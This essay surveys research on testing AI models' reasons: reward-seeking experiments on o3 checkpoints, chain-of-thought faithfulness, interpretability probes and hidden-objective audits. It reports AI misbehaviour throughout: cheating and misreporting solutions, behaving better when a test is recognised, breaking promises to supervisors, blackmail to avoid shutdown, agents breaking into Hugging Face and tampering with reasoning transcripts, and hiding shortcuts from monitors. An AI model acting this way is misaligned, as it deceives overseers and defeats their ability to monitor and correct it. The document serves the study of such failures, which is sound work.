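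In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

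### Why repair does not end

A repair usually covers only the fault that someone noticed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested a later Claude model on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and on most tasks it almost never cheated. On a quick reading, the flagged runs looked like grader mistakes. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code.

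The result comes from a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does not show that Anthropic's repairs caused the change. But a team that counted only the obvious kind of cheating would have thought the problem was nearly solved. On one task, the model's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so a model that scores well on a recognizable test may still cheat in ordinary use.

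Like the old labels, the new ones become outdated as the policy changes. Anthropic's audit showed that a more capable policy can also find loopholes its predecessor missed. After each substantial change to the policy or the reward, the team has to return to step 2 with new outputs and judgements.

The held-back set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tries ten equally good repairs, and judges score 200 answers from each. If the true approval rate is 70%, each measured rate will typically be off by about three percentage points. The team keeps the repair with the highest score, which on average will look about five points better than it is. This is best-of-n selection again, with the team choosing among repairs by an imperfect score. People also begin to design repairs around the faults that these prompts reveal, and faults that the prompts don't reveal stay in the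 model.

Tests that the team writes after training avoid some of this, because nobody could have designed the training around them. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to specify which alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI also added that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A team can protect its final measurement by keeping a second set of prompts and scoring the model's answers to them only once, shortly before release. With 200 answers, this costs another $3,300. If the result is bad and the team changes the model in response, it needs new prompts for the next final check.

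## Testing an AI's reasons by changing the situation

A good score on fresh prompts shows how a model behaves on prompts of that kind, but not why. One model may help users because its behaviour depends on what they need, while another, which researchers call a reward-seeker, may help them because its behaviour depends on what its grader (the person or program that scores its outputs) will score highly. Like the truthful and agreeable policies in the first section, these two models get the same scores wherever a competent grader scores the work. To tell them apart, a team has to find or build situations in which serving the user and getting a high score require different actions.

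Here, "reason" means only the feature of the situation on which a behaviour depends. If a model reports a bug when it expects a check and hides the bug when it expects none, then the expected check is its reason for reporting, whatever it writes about honesty. This definition doesn't depend on what the model experiences. The team can test for a reason by changing one feature, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The model's written reasoning and internal workings are separate evidence.

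### How much a passed test proves

Bayes' rule gives the value of a test result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model follows the task ÷ chance of the result if it is a reward-seeker)

Suppose a team starts with even odds. On an ordinary graded task, both kinds of model behave well equally often, so the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, even after ten thousand such tasks.

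Suppose the team builds a test in which the right action seems to earn less reward, and that a model that follows the task passes 95% of the time while a reward-seeker passes 40% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the model is following the task by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and three independent passes multiply them by about 13.4. A failure divides them by 12, since the chances of failing are 5% and 60%.

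| Evidence | Probability that the model follows the task |
|---|---|
| Any number of ordinary graded tasks | 50% |
| One pass | 70% |
| Three independent passes | 93% |
| Two passes and one failure | 32% |
| Three independent passes, starting from 10% instead of 50% | 60% |

The three tests need to be independent. If a reward-seeker passes by noticing a clue that all three share, it will pass all three or none, so three passes are no stronger evidence than one.

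A team has to estimate the 95% and the 40% by running the test on other models that it has trained to have known motives. The calculation also assumes only two possible explanations, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. If a third kind of model started out equally likely and passed 90% of the time, the probability that the tested model follows the task would be only 52% after three passes.

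### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent became good at this, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it tended to ignore the coin and run to the end.

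The reward was correct in every training level, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" always earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. More levels of the same kind or better judges would not have helped, but moving the coin immediately revealed the difference.

Moving the coin during training is also the natural fix, because an agent that just runs to the right then loses reward. Changing the situation may not fix a reward-seeker, though. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants in each new situation still gets full reward, so training doesn't penalize it.

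### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To separate the two motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used further training to teach models that the grader wants one thing and the user another. Stating this in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may recognize a test. With further training, nothing in the prompt gave the test away. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour.

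The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer. In the programming language Python, for example, single and double quotation marks around a piece of text do the same job. An AI model wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, set in a world where the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports about 4,600 documents for the grader's preference and about 4,600 for the users'. None of the documents described how AI models behave, because a model might simply have imitated the description.

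Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate of single quotes when the grader wants double

If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. (For most comparisons the researchers used the difference in log-odds, which treats a move from 50% to 90% as equal to one from 90% to 98.8%. Otherwise a habit that is already very common could hardly register a change.)

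Giving the two parties opposing preferences solved a problem that had spoiled an earlier version of the test. When the documents gave only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to serve users might copy the grader's taste as a clue to theirs. If the model has learned that users want the opposite, the aim of serving them can't explain why it copies the grader.

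To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers note that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its role least well. Even so, the result suggests that a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of the gap in a single version.

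They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding habit, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, and its gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

### What changed during OpenAI's training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earliest one did, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively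 little, so the models had not just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers do not know why.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

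| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was thought to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was thought to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Anyone who saw only those runs would have thought it was the more honest of the two checkpoints. The 87% figure was close to the checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so it was already breaking promises and the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty mostly stopped it. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

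These results come from unfinished versions of one model, before the safety training that precedes a release. A later checkpoint might also show a larger gap because it learns better from documents, or because it reasons for longer and so recalls more of them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and judged that none accounted for the change.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

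*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because working out what the grader wants helps almost everywhere, while a habit such as running to the right helps in one game.

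Suppose a training run includes 10,000 rewarded attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can be reinforced at most 100 times, but a strategy that works in all of them can still be reinforced 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

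This is awkward for developers because variety is also the usual fix for mistakes like the one with the coin. Variety removes narrow wrong goals but may promote a broad wrong one.

There is still little evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so the failed replication does not overturn the original finding. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

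### Moral performance and moral competence

The same difficulty arises with moral judgement. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026, *Nature*) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model can have the first without the second. Its training text contains so much moral argument that it may reproduce a fitting argument while its verdict depends on something else. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

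Some of the proposed tests are meant to expose imitation, and others to find positive signs of competence. In one case, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A thoughtful answer might discuss the child's unusual family relationships. If the AI objects to incest, it has probably matched the surface of the story to a familiar taboo, since nothing incestuous has happened.

A team can build such tests by changing either a morally relevant detail of a case or an irrelevant one. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to delete a colleague's files. Its verdict should depend on whether the colleague agreed, but not on whether the prompt lists "delete" as option A or option B. A model whose verdict changes with the option's letter but not with the colleague's consent lacks competence here, even if its verdict on the original case was right. Reasonable people and cultures disagree about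 many cases, so the team should choose changes whose relevance is undisputed, or accept a range of answers.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue for judging more than verdicts. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip gets about half the verdicts right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also scored whether a model identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, and noticed when it needed more information. On standard written cases, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people. The standard cases had made the task easier by pointing out what mattered. The models tested are now old, but the lesson about test design still applies.

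Scoring a model's reasoning requires a standard for good reasoning, and researchers disagree about who should supply it. *MoReBench* (2025) uses rubrics written by human experts, with more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* challenges the reliance on human-written rubrics. A model with a low score may have missed something important, or it may have raised a good point that the rubric's author did not think of. A team can find out which by having other experts answer the same cases and scoring their answers with the rubric. If they also score badly, the rubric is probably too narrow. Even a perfect rubric would not solve the facsimile problem, because a model can write down every expected consideration and still base its verdict on none of them.

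### Training that carried over, and training that did not

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action in fictional workplace dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of older Claude models.

They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model faced an unfamiliar agent task, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text about how AIs behave in stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the only change to the scenario was giving the AI a name other than Claude, which should make no moral difference.

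The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to the test, using only transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour on the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action only | about 30 million | 15% |
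| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The advice conversations in the last row hardly resembled the test. The user had the ethical problem, and the AI only talked it through, with no tools or actions to take. Yet they matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour was 19%.

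Training on the similar dilemmas did not carry over in this way. It lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. It makes a model with bad reasons more likely to pass, so by Bayes' rule a pass is weaker evidence that a model has good reasons.

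In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar effect from adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's original training text. Misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

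The models' improvement in unfamiliar situations could mean that they acquired better reasons, or that they learned a more accurate picture of what Anthropic rewards. Repeating the contrastive-belief test on these models would help to distinguish the two explanations. The models also may not have fully learned the lessons, since they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

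Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety in safety training helped. Adding descriptions of tools to chat tasks sped up improvement on the dilemmas by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. The experiment measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, not dependence on a grader, so it does not contradict the prediction that variety favours reward-seeking. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

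### Whether reasons matter if the behaviour is right

For a narrow tool, it is fair to care only about whether it does the right thing. If a program sorts invoices, and people have checked it on every kind of invoice it will receive, they gain little by finding out what its sorting depends on.

General-purpose assistants and agents meet situations that nobody has checked, where a team can predict what the model will do only from its understanding of the model's reasons. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" both fit everything the game-playing agent had done in training, but they gave opposite predictions for the first level with the coin in the middle.

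The o3 figures show that an average can hide large differences in behavior. Suppose a model, like the late checkpoint, keeps its promises 91% of the time when it thinks honesty is graded and 13% of the time when it thinks only finishing counts. If it thinks only finishing counts on 5% of its tasks, it keeps 87% of its promises overall. An audit of random tasks would find it only slightly worse than a model that keeps 91% everywhere. But it breaks nearly nine in ten promises on that 5% of tasks, which may well be unmonitored.

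Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to fail where oversight is missing, mistaken or powerless, though they accept that it would be no risk if it led to the intended behaviour everywhere. The engineer could answer that a reward-seeker is harmless if a reliable grader is always present, but previous sections have given many examples of mistaken graders. Reward-seeking also undermines the usual remedy of penalizing behaviour that developers catch, because the model may learn only that this behaviour loses reward in this setting.

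Good reasons do not guarantee good behaviour either, because a model whose actions depend on what the user needs can still misjudge those needs. These tests therefore supplement the checks on quality but cannot replace them.

### What the tests cost, and what happens when a model notices

The full contrastive-belief test takes a lot of computing. With three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions, Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint. Each copy made about 300 attempts on each of 14 sets of tasks, so the 36 copies together made roughly 150,000 attempts per checkpoint. The test took less human labour, since software can count quotation marks, but people vetted every description of the invented worlds. It also requires permission to retrain the model, which outside auditors often lack. Testing a narrower question takes much less computing, and the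 honesty experiment needed only two copies of each checkpoint.

Teams can also change the situation in the prompt, which requires no retraining. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to write a pair of scenarios that differ in one feature. Writing a hundred pairs costs $5,000, and judging the 200 answers at ten minutes each adds about $3,300. With 100 answers to each version, the team would easily detect a gap as large as the late checkpoint's 78 points, but would miss a gap like the early checkpoint's 16 points about 30% of the time.

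The version of the test that takes fewer resources is also easier for a model to recognize. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decides to follow users' wishes because it thinks graders will reward that choice, so it passes by seeking reward, which the test was meant to detect. In another, the model treats the grader's stated preference as a trap and avoids it. If recognizing tests raises a reward-seeker's pass rate from 40% to 90%, one pass raises the probability that a model follows the task from 50% to only 51%, and three passes raise it to 54%.

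Teaching a model beliefs through training reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. The researchers searched all their records and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs. But they had changed the standard method so that models would recall the beliefs more readily, and earlier work had found that this makes the beliefs slightly easier for a model to identify as implanted. Models that are better at examining their own beliefs may start to notice which ones were implanted.

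A team that uses prompts can also vary whether a scenario looks like a test, running it with and without obvious signs such as a benchmark's name or an implausibly convenient temptation. In peralice's experiment, the Claude model cheated far less when the prompt named a benchmark. When behaviour changes that much, the model's reasons include the test itself, and the team should base its estimate on the version that looks like ordinary work.

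## Reading an AI's reasoning and internal workings

Behavioural tests let researchers infer a model's reasons from what it does when the situation changes. Two other kinds of evidence are more direct. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. The other is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it reads a prompt and chooses each word.

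Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, but the model writes it, so training can change it like any other output. Activations are the computation itself, but they are long lists of numbers that people can interpret only with error-prone tools.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone reading the model's internal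 activity.

Reading the AI's written reasoning would still have been useful at the time. OpenAI says its usual chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Right answers from faulty steps

A model asked for the price of two pens at $2 each might add the number of pens to the price instead of multiplying. The answer, $4, is right, but the same method fails for three pens. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on school mathematics problems by having people look for wrong steps in solutions with the right final answer.

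Models trained only on whether the final answer was right got 16.6% of answers wrong, not much worse than the 14.8% for models trained to imitate solutions written by people. But among the right answers, 12.4% of the first group's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% of the second group's. These rates are imprecise because the judges often disagreed. The first group's rate is still higher whether a step counts as faulty only when both judges say so (2.1% versus 0.6%) or when one judge is enough (22.8% versus 8.3%).

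Process supervision rewards the steps of the reasoning as well as the final result, so it needs labels for steps. Uesato and colleagues needed only one mark from a judge to label a whole solution. The judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. The team discarded about 20% of the data because some judges agreed poorly with others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

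For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, 800,000 in total, on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. Human judges marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether each step is correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, but if one drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.27.

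The researchers then had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model trained on step labels to choose one. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the chosen solution was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison is not quite fair. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, training on step labels still gave clearly better results. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the policy, so their results don't show how a policy's reasoning changes once its steps earn reward.

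Labelling 800,000 steps at 20 seconds each would take trained judges about 4,400 hours and cost $444,000 at $100 an hour. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labelling of this kind prohibitively expensive at scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This needs no human judge, but it measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is sound, so a lucky guess halfway through a solution would score well.

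Spot checks by people have found such labels fairly accurate. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a manual check of 450 automatic step labels that corrected 46, about one in ten. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching documents and used an AI model to label the steps. People agreed with 84% of those labels. When a more capable AI model audited them, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The labels for reasoning steps depended on whether the step added "new useful information", and even careful judges may differ on that.

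*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a policy can game a reward model that scores individual steps, just as it can game one that scores whole answers.

### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

The same problem affects the models that judge answers. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so people can check whether the reasons are good. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasons given by 19 models.

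Rationale consistency is the share of human experts' reasons that a model's own reasons match. The experts' reasons came from a dataset in which they had explained their preferences. An AI model split each explanation into separate points, usually between three and seven. Each tested model had to list its five main reasons before giving its verdict. Another AI model then matched those reasons to the experts' points, and each reason could match only one point.

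In one case, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred answer B and made four points, including that answer A left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 model also chose B, and its explanation included three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but its explanation included none of them. It cited B's emojis and B's statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not count the characters.

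Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. As with rubrics for moral reasoning, a low score may only mean that the model made a valid point the expert had missed. Wu's participants justified answers they had not chosen, so people's explanations are also an imperfect standard.

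Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict's score (1 or 0) by a score for how well the reasons matched the experts'.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered, general data | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
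| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Training the reward models on verdicts alone made their stated reasons worse. Training on both verdicts and reasons also improved the verdicts, raising the larger model's average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%. A policy trained with the better-reasoned reward model scored 69% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62% for one trained with the other reward model.

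The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect different goals. Nothing in these experiments shows that, and the behavior is closer to carelessness.

When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that did not fit them. A model can therefore write good reasons without basing its verdict on them. The method barely beat the untrained model on creative writing, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training data.

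### Whether the reasoning shows what drove the answer

Step labels show whether written reasoning is sound, but not whether the model used it. A model could copy an answer from a leaked key and then write a flawless derivation, and every step would deserve a positive label. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful. They asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

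Given these figures, the absence of a hint from a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relied on the hint, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of cases where the model relied on it and never in other cases. A mention would then make the reader certain that the model relied on the hint, but the lack of one would lower the probability only from 50% to 43%.

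Both models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. But on long, difficult tasks, a model that cannot reach the answer without writing out its reasoning has to put some of the work into text, where a monitor can see it. This is the main reason chain-of-thought monitoring remains useful.

That advantage seems to be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Astra's release, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that the model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written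 sequence.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring the ability did not exist yet. The ability makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, though it does not show that a model is hiding anything.

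### The Gemini training accident

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make the reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any released model.

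During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but according to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

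To see what this does to a monitor, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would report about 10% fewer shortcuts but miss four times as many as before. Google did not directly measure the increase in shortcuts, so this example assumes that it matched the increase in the features typical of them. The fall in mentions is also much smaller than 61% because that figure counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut once instead of several times.

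Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same general pattern in 2025. Their models lost reward for openly planning to cheat, and learned to cheat without writing down the plan.

These results make process supervision harder to use. If training rewards reasoning that looks sound, then sound-looking reasoning is no longer independent evidence of how the model reached its answer. A team therefore has to decide what the reasoning is for. In a mathematics tutor, the steps are part of the product because students read them, so it makes sense to reward good ones. In an agent with access to a company's files, the reasoning is more valuable as a record of how the agent chose its actions,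 and the team should not use it to compute the reward.

A team can let the model reason freely, have it write a separate explanation for the user, and reward only the explanation. That reward may still affect the reasoning, since the same model writes both. Engineers should also check exactly which text each grader receives, because Google accidentally applied a penalty to the reasoning.

### Reading internal activity

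Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's activations represent and how they lead to its behaviour. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to distinguish examples with some property, such as cheating, from examples without it. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it as it happens. The word "know" in the title is stronger than the finding, because the signal could represent either an intention to cheat or an unusual kind of task in which cheating is common.

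Probes are harder to use when faults are rare. Suppose a run produces a million outputs, 600 of them cheats, and a probe catches 90% of the cheats while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The probe flags about 10,500 outputs, including 540 cheats. Only about one flag in 20 is right, though that is far better than the one cheat in 1,700 outputs that a person would find by reading at random. Having an expert spend ten minutes on each flag would cost about $176,000.

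Researchers can go beyond correlation by changing a model's activations and observing the effect, which they call steering. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. The researchers traced this drop to an interaction between internal features (patterns that stand for particular concepts) linked to detecting harm and to refusing, which together made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

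Removing the supposed cause removed most of the effect, which is much stronger evidence of a reason than a written explanation would be. However, seven points of the drop remain unexplained. The questions were also far simpler than an agent's work, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Steering can also test whether a model's good score depends on recognising that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an unexpected 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model might have improved, or it might have noticed that it was being tested, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered it to suppress that awareness. If misbehaviour returns under such steering, at least part of the good score came from recognising the test.

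Newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both get a higher reward when the rebuilt activations match the originals more closely. To earn a high reward, the description must therefore carry information about the activations, but it doesn't have to be true or even readable.

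The descriptions were still informative. They revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, before its release by Anthropic, apparently took a situation to be a test but did not write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, a sensible precaution because a fluent description is easy to believe.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could discover deliberately hidden reasons for a model's behaviour. They first trained a model on documents about supposed faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these faults. The model also exploited faults it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so its behaviour depended on what it had learned from the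 documents about how reward models score responses.

Four teams then investigated the model without being told how it had been trained. Three could inspect its internal activity and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective within the three days allowed. They used interpretability tools, conversations designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

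If each team had four people working eight-hour days, three days would come to 96 hours per team, or $9,600 at $100 an hour. This is affordable for a major release, but not for every copy of the model saved during training.

The result shows that an audit can work, but the conditions were favourable. The teams expected to find something, and the training data contained documents describing the faults that the model exploited. Ordinary training data would rarely describe a model's objective so directly. The fourth team failed, and outside auditors often get only the access that it had.

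AI agents can now do some of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their translation tool and had them investigate another deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the training data. A person still has to decide whether an agent's account of a model is right. For an ordinary model, nobody has a known answer to compare that account with.

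### What interpretability researchers think of their tools

The researchers who build these tools have become more modest about them. Google DeepMind's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical problems. Henry quotes the team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models and agents that reason at length in complex environments.

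Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. In the past year it has concentrated on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not mention and tracing its causes. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful, which makes the need for evidence from their internal workings more urgent, whether or not the tools are ready.

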